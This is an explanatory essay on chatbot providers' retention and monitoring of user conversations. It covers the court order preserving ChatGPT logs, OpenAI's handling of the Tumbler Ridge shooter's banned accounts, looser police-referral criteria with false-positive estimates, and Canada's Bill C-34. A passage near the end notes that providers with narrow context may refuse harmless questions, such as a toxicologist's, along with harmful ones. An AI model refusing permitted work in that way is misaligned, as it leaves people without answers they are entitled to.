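OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, feared that the company was deleting evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

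The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users, including paying ones, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI had to keep conversations that users had deleted, including ones about their health or marriages, even though those users had no part in the lawsuit. Its duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

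The order did not affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. A 30-day deletion rule is a weaker protection. It limits what a thief can find on any given day, but a court can order the deletions to stop. The case is also an example of function creep, in which data collected for one purpose serves another, because chats that OpenAI had stored for other reasons were preserved for a copyright dispute.

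### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Global News reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not tell the police about it until after the attack.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. Van Rootselaar later used a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognizing people it had banned, but it discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

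The first monitor worked in that it found the account and brought it to a person. Wider monitoring might have helped afterward by linking the second account to the first. It is impossible to say whether such monitoring would have prevented the attack, because OpenAI has not published the conversations. British Columbia asked for them and OpenAI refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

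The province sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. It alleges that the company's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that its leaders refused. No court has tested this claim. OpenAI called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and said it remained committed to working with governments and police. It has also asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims from victims and families, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

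If the allegation is true, OpenAI mishandled a correct flag, and reading more people's conversations would not have fixed that.

### Reporting users to the police

OpenAI now refers more cases. O'Leary wrote that the company had loosened its referral criteria several months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to judge that there may be an imminent risk. She wrote that under the new criteria, the company would report the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic checks of its monitors' thresholds.

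*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the previous year. A company can do this only if it has kept flagged text well beyond 30 days.

OpenAI had faced the opposite complaint months before the shooting, when it disclosed in August 2025 that it scanned conversations for plans to harm others and might report the most serious ones. Al-Sibai described the angry response in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. The anger doesn't show that people changed what they typed, but someone with violent thoughts who wants help has an obvious reason to avoid a chatbot whose operator might report them to the police. If such people stop writing to it, the monitor has no messages to check and the chatbot can't direct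 them to help.

Looser criteria also produce more mistaken reports. Suppose a service has 500 million users and 50 of them will commit serious violence in the coming year. A review process that identifies 90% of these people and wrongly reports 1 in 100,000 of everyone else would send the police 45 correct names and about 5,000 wrong ones. Some of the 5,000 might welcome a visit from a trained officer, but an armed response could endanger others, such as a teenager writing a violent story or someone in a mental health crisis.

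Police and other government agencies can also request user data, which OpenAI discloses only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but they could grow as more people confide in chatbots. Keeping data longer would also expose more of it to each request.

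### How far a provider should go

The argument for wide monitoring is that it can catch harms that narrower monitors miss, such as attacks spread over many accounts and large-scale copying of Claude. It can also benefit customers directly, for example when a provider notices that someone has stolen a company's credentials.

Narrow monitoring also has a downside for innocent users. A provider that can't tell a toxicologist from a poisoner may refuse to answer either, while one with more context could in principle block harmless work less often. For some people, being refused an answer matters more than having their question stored.

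Stored text can leak even without an attacker. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. An archive kept for account monitoring increases this risk as it grows, but a monitor that processes all text in memory and stores none of it adds little.

Data protection law gives providers a reason to keep less data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires them to collect personal data for stated purposes and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than those purposes need. A provider can justify keeping logs for 30 days by pointing to attacks that unfold over weeks. Keeping innocent users' text for two years is harder to justify, unless the provider can show what the second year of data helps it catch.

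Under Canada's Bill C-34, a new regulator would issue guidelines on when online services should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. The bill, as published by the Parliament of Canada, would also require regulated chatbot services to take emergency measures in a crisis.

Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists free expression and protection from unreasonable search among the constitutional rights the bill engages. The protection from unreasonable search applies to intrusions by the state. A company that scans chats under its own rules acts as a private business, but the distinction between company and state becomes harder to maintain if a regulator tells the company what to report.

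An Epoch Times article, republished by a Canadian civil-liberties group, objects that the bill would turn chatbot companies into intermediaries between users and the police. It cites penalties of up to 3% of global revenue and unclear duties. A company that risks a large fine for missing a threat but none for a needless report has a strong incentive to report more people. Clear guidelines could reduce that incentive if they also specified when a company should not call the police.
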